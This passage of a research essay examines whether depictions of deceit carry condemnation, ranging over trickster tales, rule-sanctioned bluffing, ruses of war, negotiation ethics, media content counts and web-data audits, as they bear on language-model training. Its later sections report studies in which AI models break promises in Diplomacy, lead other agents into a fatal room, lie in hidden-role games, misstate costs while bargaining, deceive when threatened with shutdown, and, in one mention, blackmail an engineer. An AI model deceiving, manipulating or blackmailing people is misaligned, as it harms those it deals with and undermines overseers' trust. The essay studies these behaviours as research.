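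Boston University's *Allure of the Antihero* describes another experiment by the same two researchers that did vary the character's motive. Two groups aged 19 to 30 read about a protagonist who does something bad, either selfishly or for someone else's sake. Readers judged the altruistic protagonist more kindly. The article's example is Walter White in the television series *Breaking Bad*, who has cancer and starts making methamphetamine so his family will have money after his death. The researchers also found that people tended to think better of a character when the story turned out well. A trickster may therefore gain some approval simply by winning, whatever the victim was like.

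### Does the praise depend on the victim?

These stories can be read as carrying a conditional rule that deceit is fine against the strong, the greedy or the cruel. That would explain why Homer can applaud Odysseus and condemn Aegisthus, and why *The Sting* makes Lonnegan responsible for a murder. In *Lazarillo*, Lázaro comes close to stating the condition when he watches a seller of indulgences fake a miracle to get money out of a congregation, then reflects on how many such tricks these men must play on innocent people.

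On the other reading, the stories praise cleverness itself, and the victim's faults are there to keep the audience comfortable. Athena's smile when Odysseus lies to her supports this reading, because she admires the lie's skill even though the shepherd she is disguised as has done nothing to deserve it.

The two readings lead to the same judgment whenever the victim is a brute, so only stories with innocent victims help tell them apart. In one of Harris's stories, Rabbit, Fox and Possum keep their butter in a spring. Rabbit pretends that his wife is dying, slips away and eats all the butter, then smears traces of it on Possum's mouth while Possum sleeps. Possum denies the theft and proposes that all three jump over a fire, saying the thief will fall in. Rabbit and Fox clear it, but Possum falls in and dies.

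If the rule were conditional, Rabbit should lose the storyteller's favour here. The little boy protests that Possum never stole the butter. Uncle Remus admits that it looks very wrong, but says that many people have to suffer for other people's sins. He doesn't blame Rabbit, and nobody in the tale finds out what Rabbit did. In the next tale a terrapin cheats Rabbit in a race by posting identical relatives along the course, but that has nothing to do with Possum. Pure admiration for cleverness doesn't fit very well either, because then Uncle Remus would have nothing to concede. Harris invented both the old man and the boy, so their exchange is better evidence of how a white author in 1880 expected a child to react than of what enslaved listeners thought.

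Other hard cases are similar. Reynard eats a hare and gives a ram a bag containing its head to carry to the king. The ram dies for it, but the fox still ends up in favour. After the suitors are dead and there is nobody left to hide from, Odysseus visits his grieving old father and pretends to be a stranger. He gives in and tells the truth only when Laertes pours dust over his own head. In the film *Paper Moon* (1973), a con man sells Bibles to new widows by claiming that their husbands had ordered them. The little girl who works with him charges a rich widow more and gives a Bible to a poor one with a houseful of children. The audience is meant to love them both, and the girl's adjustments make that easier, but the widows who pay have done nothing wrong.

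So the condition seems to be real but weak. Storytellers usually prefer a victim who deserves it and often show some discomfort when the victim doesn't, but they seldom stop liking the trickster.

One tale in *Uncle Remus* shows how broadly the condition can be applied. A sparrow overhears Rabbit boasting that he will make a fool of Fox, and threatens to tell. Rabbit gets to Fox first and tells him the sparrow has been spreading stories about him, and Fox eats the bird. Uncle Remus tells this to the boy as a warning against telling tales. The sparrow was weak and was going to tell the truth, but he gets the blame because he was an informer. For people living under slavery, an informer was probably more dangerous than a liar, so the judgement may have made sense to the first tellers, but without that background it looks like a rule against honesty.

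Many of the lessons the tellers state are about prudence. When the boy complains that the terrapin cheated, Uncle Remus agrees, says that cheating is catching, and tells him to watch out that nobody cheats him. In Project Gutenberg's *Uncle Remus and Brer Rabbit*, Rabbit sends the other animals past a pack of dogs to a barbecue that probably doesn't exist, and the moral is to find out who is running a barbecue before you go. The boy wants to know whether the dogs hurt anyone. Caxton's advice about Reynard was also about prudence, but he added that readers shouldn't use the tricks.

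A learner would behave very differently depending on which of these lessons it absorbed. With the prudential lesson, it would telephone the bank before writing Rudd a cheque, but it would have no view on whether to forge the letter. If it had learned to admire cleverness, it would see no reason to spare Mrs Tansley, and might think the deliberate spelling mistake was the best thing in the story. The conditional rule would protect her, since she isn't strong, greedy or cruel. But a learner that followed this rule would have to decide for itself who deserves to be deceived, and Bandura's list suggests that people easily find reasons. The engineer in Anthropic's blackmail test had the power to shut the model down and was having an affair, so he would be a fairly suitable victim by the standards of these stories.

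## Deception permitted by rules: games, war, espionage and negotiation

*Sanctioned deception* is deceit that the rules of an activity permit. A poker player who bets heavily on a worthless hand has done what the game allows, and a friend who folds a better hand has no grounds for complaint. The player doesn't need to be forgiven, whereas a trickster's audience may forgive a lie because it likes the liar or dislikes the victim.

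Deception permitted by rules is different from deceit that nobody happens to condemn, though the two are easy to confuse. The barest version of Rudd's swindle doesn't blame him, but no rule allowed him to forge a bank's letter, and Mrs Tansley could have gone to the police. As a rough test, a deception is not permitted if the deceived person could take the matter to a referee, a court or the other players and win. Permitted deception also tends to have limits. A poker player may bluff but may not mark the cards, and an army may build dummy tanks but may not open fire from behind a white flag.

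Bluffing at poker isn't a vice, so a poker manual that never condemns it is a weak counterexample to the claim that most depictions of vice carry condemnation. But training a language model on the manual still exposes it to a good deal of text about misleading people and nothing against doing so.

### Poker and Diplomacy

Players may deceive each other in a game because they have all consented to it. Everyone at a poker table knows that a bet may misrepresent a hand, and anyone who dislikes this can leave.

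Good poker play also requires bluffing. According to *Analysis of Bluffing by DQN and CFR in Leduc Hold'em Poker* (2025), a player who bets only on strong hands can be exploited, because opponents can read the bets. A simplified last round shows how often to bluff. Suppose the pot holds $100 and the bettor, who has either a certain winner or a certain loser, bets another $100. An opponent who calls risks $100 to win $200, so calling breaks even if one bet in three is a bluff. The opponent should always fold if the bettor bluffs less often than that, and always call if the bettor bluffs more often.

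The board game Diplomacy permits verbal lies. Seven players, each running a European power before the First World War, negotiate in private, write their orders in secret and reveal them at the same time. The rules don't hold anyone to a promise, so a player may swear to support an ally's attack and then seize one of the ally's provinces. The ally may resent the betrayal but has no right under the rules to get the province back.

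### Ruses, perfidy and spies

Soldiers don't agree to be deceived, so in war the permission has to come from law. The main text is Article 37 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which came into force in 1978 and appears in the ICRC's *Protocols Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* (2010). It prohibits killing, injuring or capturing an adversary by *perfidy*, which means leading him to believe that the law of armed conflict entitles him to protection, or obliges him to give it, with the intent to betray that belief. Examples in the article include feigning surrender, wounds or civilian status.

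Ruses of war are lawful, and CCDCOE's *Perfidy and ruses of war* lists camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation as examples. The Allies used such a ruse in 1944, when dummy equipment and false radio traffic helped persuade the Germans that the main landing would come near Calais. Perfidy is prohibited, and the Ukrainian Red Cross' *What Is Perfidy and Why Is It Prohibited under International Humanitarian Law?* gives the example of a combatant who pretends to be wounded and kills the person who comes to help. A ruling reproduced by the Case Matrix Network cites a 1972 decision in which Nigeria's Supreme Court held that rebels must not pose as civilians while carrying out military operations.

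A dummy tank and a feigned wound are both false signals, and making either convincing takes much the same skill. But the tank exploits the enemy's estimate of where the danger lies, while the feigned wound exploits his willingness to obey the laws of war. If enough soldiers faked wounds, nobody would risk helping those who were really hurt.

Specialists disagree about what the law prohibits. Article 37 prohibits capture as well as killing and wounding by such deception, but the United States' manual on the law of war suggests that it may be lawful to capture an enemy by tricking him in this way. The statute of the International Criminal Court covers only treacherous killing and wounding.

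Espionage is odder, because a government authorises its spies to lie and the government they lie to may imprison them for it. The usual justification is necessity, which the person deceived has no reason to accept.

Instruction in these subjects seldom condemns deceit. Sun Tzu's *The Art of War* says in its first chapter that "all warfare is based on deception", and advises a general to seem unable to attack when he is able, and far away when he is near. The chapter on spies describes five kinds, including "doomed" spies, whom the general allows to pick up false information so that they will carry it to the enemy. The same chapter does condemn a general who prolongs a war because he grudges the money for spies, which Sun Tzu calls the height of inhumanity.

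*The Double-Cross System* is similar. J. C. Masterman, an Oxford historian, wrote it in 1945 as an internal report on how Britain had turned German spies into double agents, and published it in 1972. It explains how such agents can be used, for example to work out the enemy's plans from the questions he asks them. It also advises that an agent should, as far as possible, actually do the things he reports having done, so that he gets the details right. The same advice would serve any liar well. Masterman didn't need to say that it was meant for a war against Nazi Germany, because his readers had just fought one.

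### What a negotiator may misstate

Negotiators rely mostly on custom, which American legal ethics rules partly record. Rule 4.1(a) of the American Bar Association's Model Rules forbids a lawyer acting for a client to knowingly "make a false statement of material fact or law to a third person". The official comment narrows what counts as a fact. As quoted in PLI's *Misrepresenting the Client's "Bottom Line"*, it says that under "generally accepted conventions in negotiation", people do not ordinarily take certain statements as statements of material fact. These include estimates of the price or value of the thing for sale and a party's stated intentions about what settlement it would accept.

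The law firm Stinson discusses a lawyer who is trying to buy a company and has an expert valuation of $15 a share and authority to pay that much. The comment's wording appears to cover the lawyer saying that the business is worth only $10, which is an estimate of value, or that $12 is "all I will offer", which is a statement of intention. It would not cover a claim that the expert's valuation was $10.

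The Law for Lawyers Today's *Must lawyers always tell the truth even when negotiating settlement agreements* (2024) gives an example of a forbidden lie, in which a lawyer states a false cost per employee while knowing that the true cost is $20. A lawyer may therefore lie about what the client will pay but not about what something costs. Lawyers have more latitude to stay silent, since they generally have no duty to tell the other side relevant facts, according to the version of the comment in Kansas Courts' *Rule 4.1*.

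The permission to deceive depends on both sides knowing the convention. An opposing lawyer will discount "this is our final offer", but a widow selling her husband's car to a dealer may well believe it.

### Carr's comparison with poker

Albert Carr made the boldest case for extending such permissions in "Is Business Bluffing Ethical?", published in the *Harvard Business Review* in 1968. By bluffing he meant conscious misstatement, exaggeration and the concealment of pertinent facts, which goes well beyond asking prices. A lecture outline, *Albert Carr "Is Business Bluffing Ethical?"*, separates his claims about how business works from his claims about what is right. With the comparison to poker added, the argument runs roughly like this:

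1. Ordinary business practice breaks the rules of ordinary morality, such as the golden rule and telling the whole truth.
2. Most business people accept this practice as permissible.
3. Anyone who refuses to take part is at a serious disadvantage.
4. Business has the impersonal character of a game, and a game has its own ethics.
5. So these practices are legitimate, and business people ought to follow them.

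The first three premises don't establish the conclusion, since plenty of wrong practices have been common, profitable and acceptable to the people who profited from them. The argument therefore depends mainly on the fourth. In the passages collected in *Albert Carr on Business Ethics*, Carr supports it by pointing out that nobody thinks less of a poker player for bluffing, even when the victim is a friend. He also kept a limit from the game by holding that business people should bluff only within the law, which would have ruled out Rudd's forged letter.

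The philosopher Daryl Koehn replied in "Business and Game-Playing: The False Analogy" (*Journal of Business Ethics*, 1997), arguing that business and games are fundamentally unlike each other, so a permission that holds in poker doesn't carry over. One plain difference is that poker players choose to play and can stop when they like, whereas most people have to buy food and earn a wage. The Theology of Work project makes the related point that bluffing seems acceptable because we assume everyone knows it may happen. Carr's second premise covers only what business people accept, and their customers and employees may not have accepted it.

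Koehn's objection seems right about most of what Carr defended. But Carr's comparison fits some cases, such as two experienced buyers haggling over a shipment of steel, where each expects the other not to be fully truthful about price. The comment to Rule 4.1 covers roughly the same cases.

### Tactics without their limits

In all these cases, the deceit is usually permitted by the setting, such as a card game or a war, and writers seldom repeat this beside each tactic. A poker manual explains when to make a large bet with a weak hand without mentioning that the other players have agreed to allow bluffing, because its readers already know that.

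A language model has to infer from the text that a deception is permitted. Often it can, because it can learn to associate bluffs with nearby words like "pot" and "fold". General advice is harder to tie to a particular setting. "Seem weak when you are strong" could be advice for a military commander, a card player or a dishonest salesman. Publishers have long sold *The Art of War* to managers, and Carr openly proposed applying the ethics of poker to business. People who borrow a tactic from another setting may not learn the limits on its use there. *The Art of War* contains nothing like Article 37, so a manager who learns from it to feign weakness doesn't learn which kinds of feigning soldiers regard as treachery.

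A model that has learned that deceit is generally wrong could still mistake a salary negotiation, or a shared task with points attached, for a situation where deceit is allowed.

### Models playing games

The best-known early case is Cicero, which Meta built in 2022 to play Diplomacy. It played at a human level. Meta had trained it to be honest, but later researchers documented it deceiving its allies. Ordinary language models can now play the full game. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) had each model it tracked play France in eight games, and used a second model to identify the promises France made. The share of promises broken ranged from 35.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 51.2% for Kimi K2. The count includes failures to act, so some of the broken promises may reflect confusion rather than deliberate betrayal.

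Researchers sometimes score deception as a skill. *Poker Arena* (2026) counts a bet as a bluff attempt when the model's expected share of the pot is below 35%, and gives points for bluffs that succeed and that the model's reasoning shows to be deliberate. In its worked example, Grok attempted six bluffs and four succeeded. The judging model rated all six as intentional.

*Four Bridges* (Casey, Simeone and colleagues, 2026) treats deceit as a fault. In its game, four agents choose among four rooms. Three rooms contain food, which gives two points to an agent alone in a room, one point each to two who share, and nothing to a larger group. An agent that chooses the fourth, the death room, loses a point. One agent knows which room that is, and the others don't know that anyone has been told. Every agent is told to maximise its score. The informed agent is also told that its knowledge is secret,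 but it is never told to deceive. Eight frontier models each played the informed agent 49 times.

The informed agent behaved deceptively in 73% of the 392 runs. The rate was 6% for GPT-5.6 Terra and 100% for Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6. The two Claude models mostly proposed the death room to another player, while Grok 4.6 mostly kept quiet or went along with a plan that sent somebody there. Casey and colleagues count keeping quiet in this way as deception, though many card players would not.

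Two variations help show whether the models thought the game permitted deception. In one, the researchers told the informed agent that the death room was permanently fatal. Only Claude Opus 5's deception rate changed much, falling from 100% to 76%. One would expect so little change overall if the models regarded the deaths as part of a game. In the other, the researchers told all four agents that one of them knew which room was fatal. Deception fell sharply in six of the eight models, and GPT-5.6 Sol's rate went from 90% to zero. The scoring hadn't changed, so a belief that games permit deceit can't explain the fall. Casey and colleagues suspect that the other agents pressed the informed one to identify itself. Most models then disclosed the room, though Grok 4.6 accounted for 28 of the 42 runs classed as making a false statement, nearly all of them denials that it knew anything.

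Casey and colleagues warn that a model may weigh the consequences of deceit less heavily in a game than it would at work. *LieCraft* (Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues, 2026) introduces a hidden-role game designed to test this. Its mechanics are the same whether it is presented as a fantasy quest or in one of nine more realistic settings, including a hospital and an insurer. Players choose whether to be saboteurs. All 12 models in the study were willing to act unethically, hide their intentions and lie outright.

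Models also deceive outside games. *DecepEval* (2026) gave nine frontier models tasks from 28 professional scenarios, each in a neutral version and a version with an added inducement, such as pressure or a conflict of interest. The inducements increased deception even in models that seldom deceived without them. Games don't always lead models to deceive, either. In *Lying to Win* (2026), three models played a version of 20 Questions and never deceived in the plain game. Defining winning and losing made little difference, but threatening to shut the models down led some of them to deceive.

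How often a model breaks its word depends heavily on the game. *When Agents Lie* (2026) had models announce a move and then make one. GPT-5.2's move contradicted its announcement in 96.7% of trials of a game about sharing a restaurant bill, but in 15.3% of trials of another game. Some of the contradictions were harmless. In the restaurant game, Llama agents repeatedly said they would order the expensive dish and then ordered the cheap one, which left everybody better off.

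Two studies varied whether agents were allowed to deceive. Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026), in *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, had 20 agents running on gpt-5-mini compete for resources and declare whom they would attack next. The agents made some false declarations even when the prompt didn't mention lying, and made them more often when told that lying was allowed. The extra lies were mainly bluffs and diversions rather than attacks on neighbours whom the agent had promised to leave alone. In the bidding contests of *Evolving Deception* (2026), permission raised GPT-5's density of deceptive content from 0.64 to 0.78 but didn't help it win. Agents in those contests also deceived at high rates without permission.

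Models also lied when the rules prohibited it. In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) placed 38 models in a hidden-role game, just as the other players demand to know which side they are on. The game had a law against lying but no way to enforce it, and every model lied at least once. Some models had only two trials, so the results are little evidence of how often they lie. The models may also have treated the law as part of the fiction, since the game was based on a parlour game that depends on lying.

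These results suggest that models respond to permission to deceive, but that what they would gain from a lie and whether anyone is likely to ask often matter more.

### Models that bargain

In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had models haggle over groceries such as rice and tinned tuna. Each side had a *reservation price*, the most the buyer would pay or the least the seller would take, and the researchers varied who knew the other side's price. Five models each took part in 320 trials. A judging model scored the better-informed side's honesty about its own price from 0 for outright lies to 4 for complete helpfulness, with 2 for withholding information without lying. When only one side knew both prices, every model averaged between 1.01 and 1.26, close to 1, the score for statements that are technically true but misleading.

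An American lawyer would judge these scores less harshly, because most of the conduct in question is misleading talk about the lowest or highest price an agent would accept, which the comment to Rule 4.1 largely permits. But some models went further. A seller running on Claude Opus 4.7 misrepresented its cost twice in one bargain, and a false cost is the lawyers' own example of a forbidden lie. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) found that models, GPT-o4-mini most of all, invented fallback deals. These models had learned to overstate their bargaining position without learning the customary limits on doing so.

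The lies weren't profitable. In the groceries study, the side that knew less got the better price, apparently because the informed side drifted towards the other side's opening figure.

Miceli-Barone and colleagues then trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, using its own profit as the reward, with no term for deceit. The trained buyer's honesty score fell by 0.35 and the trained seller's by as much as 0.72, and both got better prices. One trained seller's average price exceeded the most the groceries were worth to the buyer, who would have done better to refuse the deal.

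## How often depicted manipulation is condemned

Plenty of writing about deceit doesn't condemn it, including trickster tales, poker manuals and accounts of haggling. These examples don't establish how common such writing is, and nobody appears to have published a count for the text that language models train on. The claim that most depictions of manipulation come with condemnation therefore rests on impressions.

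The closest measurements of how often depicted manipulation is condemned come from research on other questions. Media researchers have counted how often television programmes punish or criticise violence, and computer scientists have sorted web pages by whether they promote harm or only discuss it.

### Violence on American television

In 1993, while Congress was considering bills to regulate television, Senator Paul Simon and other policymakers called on the entertainment industry to look harder at how it depicted violence. The cable companies' trade association responded by paying $3.3 million for an independent study by researchers at four universities. An encyclopedia article, *National Television Violence Study*, reports that the researchers recorded more than 8,000 hours of television between 1994 and 1997, choosing over 9,500 programmes at random from 23 channels. They left out breaking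 news, game shows, religious programmes, infomercials and instructional shows.

The researchers defined violence as the use or credible threat of physical force, with intent to physically harm a living being. They also counted some scenes that showed the injuries but not the attack. Psychological harm didn't count, so neither Rudd's forged letter nor anything Iago whispers to Othello would have qualified.

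Each year more than fifty undergraduates learned the definitions in about sixty hours of classes and practice, then coded programmes on their own. They answered questions about single violent incidents between a perpetrator and a victim, whole scenes, such as a bar fight, and entire programmes. Hwang (2001) explains in *Violence on American Television* that coders recorded punishment scene by scene, then judged its overall pattern after watching the whole programme.

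In 71% of violent scenes, nobody showed remorse, criticised the violence or was penalised for it at the time. More than a third of violent programmes had bad characters who were never punished.

The share of violence counted as unpunished can depend heavily on whether coders judge scenes or whole programmes. Suppose a gangster beats up a different shopkeeper in each of nine scenes, and the police arrest him during a fight in the tenth. A coder judging each scene would record 90% of the violent scenes as unpunished, while a coder judging the whole programme would record that the villain was punished. Subtracting the programme figure from 100 gives nearly two-thirds, but this overstates the share of violent programmes that punished their villains, because some have no villains.

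The 71% figure counts scenes with no remorse, criticism or penalty. The other 29% had at least one of these, so someone criticised the violence during the scene in at most 29% of scenes, and possibly far fewer. Fewer than 5% of violent programmes had an antiviolence message, and only 15% showed any lasting harm to the victim's family, friends or community.

Some of the uncriticised violence wasn't vice, though. Good characters started nearly 40% of the incidents, and few viewers expect a detective who shoots a kidnapper to show remorse. Hwang, who reanalysed the third year's programmes, found that purely good characters were more likely than others to fight to protect someone's life, and that programmes usually presented their violence as justified. So these figures don't directly show how often even physical wrongdoing is condemned.

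The coders agreed at least 80% of the time on nearly every measure, but chance could account for much of that agreement. Two coders who each marked a random 71% of scenes as free of remorse, criticism and penalty would agree on about 59% of scenes (0.71² + 0.29²).

The programmes are now about thirty years old. In 2022, Karyn Riddle and Nicole Martins published a twenty-year update on prime-time television, according to Riddle's academic CV (Riddle, 2025).

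### Gossip and false friends

Ten years before that update, Martins and Wilson (2012) studied something closer to manipulation. In *Mean on the Screen*, they looked for social aggression in the 50 programmes most popular with children aged 2 to 11. According to Health24's *Social bullying common in childrens television* (2013), this included cruel gossip and the manipulation of friendships. They found social aggression in 92% of the programmes, at about 14 incidents an hour. It was more likely than physical aggression to come from an attractive character, to appear in a humorous context, and to be neither rewarded nor punished. If writing follows the same pattern, figures for violence are a poor guide to manipulation, because manipulation more often has no consequences for the manipulator.

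*An Analysis of Social Aggression in Tweens' Favorite TV Shows*, a conference poster by Cribbs and Newell (2018), reported that 42% of socially aggressive acts were rewarded. Cribbs and Newell also counted 1.22 acts a minute, or about 73 an hour, five times Martins and Wilson's rate. Programmes for tweens may be nastier than those for small children, but a gap that size probably means the two teams were counting different things. Anyone who counts manipulation in text will have the same problem unless the definition is very exact.

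*Moral clarity decreases as viewer age increases* (2022) analysed 30 popular children's television programmes. It treated moral cues as clear when good acts brought rewards or came from heroes, and when bad acts brought punishment or came from villains. Programmes popular with children aged 6 to 17 had more ambiguous cues than those popular with children aged 2 to 5. Most text on the web is for adults, so if the trend continues past 17, that text will be more ambiguous still, though a study of children's programmes can't establish this.

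### What audits of web text count

Common Crawl is a public archive of web pages from which many developers take training text. C4 and FineWeb are filtered versions of it made by other teams. In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4 Omni, an OpenAI model, to sort a million pages from each. Their detailed prompt covered five kinds of harm: hate and violence, ideological harm such as misinformation, sexual content, illegal activities, and self-inflicted harm. For each kind, a page was *toxic* if it promoted the harm or gave instructions for it, *topical* if it discussed the subject without promoting it, and *safe* if it had nothing to do with it.

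These are the percentages of pages they found in each collection:

| Collection | Toxic, any harm | Topical, any harm | Toxic, illegal activities | Topical, illegal activities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 4.1% | 3.4% | 0.8% | 0.6% |
| C4 | 2.1% | 6.8% | 0.7% | 1.2% |
| FineWeb | 3.9% | 10.6% | 0.9% | 2.4% |

The scheme has no category for manipulation. The closest is illegal activities, where a detailed guide to financial fraud counts as toxic, but hacking (33%) and smuggling (47%) accounted for most of the toxic pages in that category. A story about a nephew who flatters an old woman into giving up her house would probably count as safe.

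The topical label covers neutral treatment as well as disapproval, so dividing the topical pages by the topical and toxic pages together doesn't give a rate of disapproval that could support the first premise. For illegal activities in FineWeb, the result is 2.4 out of 3.3, or 73%. For hate and violence, Mendu and colleagues' definition of topical includes both constructive criticism of violent ideologies and neutral documentation of extremist activities, and their example is an encyclopedia's history of American riots. The label would apply both to a court report that stated what Rudd typed, what Mrs Tansley paid him and when his train left, and to an editorial calling him a disgrace.

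The same division gives only 43% for Common Crawl, although FineWeb is built from Common Crawl pages. Mendu and colleagues found more news, health and law pages in the filtered collections and more shopping sites in the raw archive, and they think this explains much of the difference in topical text. A developer can therefore change the proportion considerably by choosing which pages to keep.

To check the labels, two in-house experts independently labeled 491 English pages. Their agreement was 0.77 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. By the experts' labels, 87% of the pages that the prompt marked as toxic were toxic, and the prompt identified 79% of the toxic pages. For hate and violence, these figures fell to 73% and 61%. Mendu and colleagues attribute the drop to pages that report a hateful remark or a violent incident without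 justifying it. A smaller model they trained on the prompt's labels often made the same mistake.

That mistake would badly distort a count of condemnation, which depends on distinguishing writers who repeat something from writers who mean it. The 491 pages also contained a much higher share of harmful material than the web does. When toxic pages are rarer, a larger share of the pages a classifier flags will usually be false alarms.

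Filters that developers have used to clean training text can be much cruder, and some are just lists of words. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, tested four filters on Common Crawl sentences that mentioned gender or a region of origin. Two linguistics students read 500 of the sentences and decided whether to remove each one. They would have kept 88.5% of those the filters flagged. One filter flagged a sentence about examining the inside of a wart.

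Stranisci and colleagues deliberately included many sentences on which the automatic systems disagreed, so 88.5% isn't an estimate for flagged text in general. The students made the same decision 85% of the time, but their kappa, another statistic that corrects for chance, was only 0.46. That implies they would have agreed on about 72% of the sentences by chance, because they wanted to keep most of them.

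### Labels for a writer's stance

To count how often writers condemn the manipulation they depict, we need labels for their attitude to it. Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) provide labels in *Calling the Bluff* that would work as a starting point. While building a detector for harmful chat, they had a language model label the stance of dialogues as endorsed, rejected, reported, hypothetical or unclear.

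Most versions of Rudd's swindle fit these labels. The narrator who calls it wicked rejects it, the narrator who admires it endorses it, and the barest version reports it. A bank's training leaflet that asks staff to imagine a customer with a forged letter would be hypothetical, and a version whose narrator might be joking would be unclear. The version in which the constables meet the train is harder to label, because its narrator only reports the swindle and the disapproval comes from what happens to Rudd.

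Yu and colleagues kept the stance labels as background information. They didn't check the labels against human judgement or train their detector to predict them, so they give no estimate of how common each stance is.

A small test shows how badly detectors can handle stance. It used 60 pairs of dialogues, half in Chinese and half in English. Both dialogues in a pair ended with the same line, but the earlier lines showed that one was reporting or opposing something harmful, while the other was endorsing it or recruiting for it. Seven trained detectors read the full dialogues. The best detector classified both dialogues correctly in 2 of the 60 pairs, and four of the seven got no pairs right. Random guessing on each dialogue would get about 15 pairs right.

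All seven detectors flagged the harmless dialogues more often than the harmful ones. They wrongly flagged 55% to 72% of the harmless dialogues and caught only 38% to 58% of the harmful ones. This could happen if the detectors were reacting to ugly words, since people who oppose a crime often name it more plainly than people who are recruiting for it. Yu and colleagues wrote and labelled the pairs themselves, without independent review, and regard the test as exploratory. The detectors were also built on a small model with about 100 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and current large models would very likely do better. Still, detectors in the same study scored above 0.85 out of 1 at naming the type of harm in a dialogue, so a classifier that identifies subject matter well may still fail to recognise stance.

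### Designing the missing count

A useful count would start from the text a particular model trains on. Developers filter their sources, remove duplicates and repeat some collections several times, and a few rewrite harmful web text before training. A figure for raw Common Crawl might therefore not match the training data of any actual model.

Researchers would also need to define manipulation as carefully as the television researchers defined violence. They might count any attempt to influence someone by deceiving them or exploiting a weakness, if that person would object once they understood what was happening. Poker bluffs and lawful ruses should have a separate tag, because nobody expects a writer to condemn them. Phishing emails and fake reviews also need their own tag, because they are attempts to manipulate the reader rather than depictions of manipulation, though models train on them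 too.

The television figures show why one unit of analysis isn't enough. Coders could first mark the passage where the manipulation happens and record any judgement there, then record what the rest of the document adds. The second step matters most for long works, where punishment may come hundreds of pages after the manipulation.

For each passage, coders could choose one of the five stances and note who holds it, since a narrator may endorse what the victim condemns. They should record penalties and harm to the victim separately from the stance. Otherwise, the results would not show how often writers say that manipulation is wrong.

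Some cases would need a ruling before coding starts. Masterman's report on double agents gives advice on how to deceive an enemy, so *endorsed* seems the right label, along with the tag for permitted deception. A historian's account of the same operation, if it offers no comment, would be labelled *reported*. The bare account of Rudd's swindle would get the same label, even if the coder feels sorry for Mrs Tansley.

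*The Moralization Corpus* (2025), which marks moralising language in parliamentary debates, news articles, online discussions and other texts, is a helpful model for training the coders. Its annotators were taught to attend to how the language works and to set aside whether they agreed with it, and a further review settled disagreements. A count of manipulation would need the same discipline, as well as some coders who know the cultures that the texts come from, since outsiders could miss a judgement like the one in the story of the Winnebago chief's feast.

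Most web pages contain no manipulation, so coders would waste a lot of time reading a simple random sample. Mendu and colleagues dealt with a similar problem by writing a deliberately over-inclusive prompt, which cut a million pages to about 50,000. Researchers could sample from the pages that pass such a screen, including every genre and length, and then weight the results to restore the original proportions.

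Researchers would also have to read some of the rejected pages to estimate how many depictions of manipulation the screen missed. Suppose that half of the 50,000 pages that pass, or 25,000, depict manipulation. If just one in 200 of the 950,000 rejected pages does too, the screen has missed another 4,750, or about 16% of all the pages that depict it.

The missed pages would probably differ from the pages the screen found. A screen that relied on loaded words like *fraud*, *cheated* and *betrayed* would find manipulation more easily when the page condemned it, which would make condemnation look more common than it is.

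The final sample does not need to be very large. If 1,000 randomly chosen passages were coded without error and 55% of them condemned the manipulation, the margin of error would be about three percentage points. Weighting the sample, or taking several passages from the same book, would usually widen that margin.

### Counting documents or counting tokens

The result also depends on whether researchers count documents or tokens. In a hypothetical collection, 900 fables of 500 tokens each condemn a trickster, and 100 manuals of 10,000 tokens each neutrally explain deceptive tactics. The fables make up 90% of the documents but about 31% of the tokens.

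| Type of text | Documents | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Condemning fables | 900 (90%) | 450,000 (31%) |
| Neutral manuals | 100 (10%) | 1,000,000 (69%) |

Both sets of percentages are correct. A researcher who counted documents could report that condemnation is nearly universal, while one who counted tokens could report that most of the text lacks it. A model in pretraining makes a prediction at each token, so the token percentages better reflect how much of the training each kind of text takes up.

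Even that figure overstates how much of the text condemns manipulation, because most of a fable is story. If the moral at the end of each takes 25 tokens, the 900 morals total 22,500 tokens, about 1.6% of the collection. If the developer trained on the fables three times and on the manuals once, the fables' share of the tokens would rise to 57%.

A share as small as 1.6% might still be enough to have a large effect, at least in teaching a model what people believe. *Social Priors* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers replaced part of a fixed quantity of web text with documents that gave an antisocial picture of AI users. When those documents made up 1% of the tokens, the trained models' endorsement of that picture reached 64.4%, compared with 13.3% after training on web text alone.

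However, behaviour didn't follow directly from endorsement. At 1%, two versions of the antisocial documents led to the same level of endorsement, but in a task that involved sending money, models trained on one version sent $4.38 on average and models trained on the other sent $5.41. A token count would give the two versions the same weight, so it could not have predicted this difference.

### Correcting for a classifier's mistakes

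People can read a thousand passages but not a whole training corpus, so a full count would need a classifier. The classifier's mistakes can change the result substantially.

Suppose a classifier labels 70% of passages as condemning the manipulation they depict. When researchers test it on passages that people have already labelled, it correctly identifies 95% of those that condemn the manipulation (its *sensitivity*) but only 60% of those that don't (its *specificity*). It wrongly labels the other 40% of non-condemning passages as condemning, perhaps because it treats any mention of a crime as disapproval.

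The observed share combines correct labels and false alarms:

observed share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

Solving for the true share gives:

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With these numbers, the share of passages that condemn the manipulation is 0.30 ÷ 0.55, or about 55%. As a check, if about 545 of 1,000 passages condemn it, the classifier correctly marks 518 of them and wrongly marks 182 of the other 455, for a total of 700.

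Epidemiologists use the same correction when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Its accuracy depends on how well researchers know the error rates. If the specificity were 0.50, the true share would be 44%, and if it were 0.70, the true share would be 62%. If researchers had estimated the specificity from 200 passages that did not condemn manipulation, its margin of error would be about seven points. Even if they knew the other numbers perfectly, the true share could be anywhere from roughly 48% to 60%. They could not tell whether most of the passages condemned manipulation, even though their classifier had labeled 70% of them as condemning it.

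Researchers would also have to measure error rates separately for each genre. Mendu and colleagues' prompt had particular trouble with pages that reported harm, and a stance classifier might well mislabel plain news reports as condemning more often than it mislabels manuals. If researchers applied a single correction to the whole corpus, a developer who added more news would appear to have added more condemnation.

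## What a next-token predictor learns from a framed passage

Even if most depictions of manipulation include condemnation, a model trained on them might not connect the judgement with the act. What it learns depends on what the training loss rewards and on whether the judgement comes before or after the act.

### The loss and the order of words

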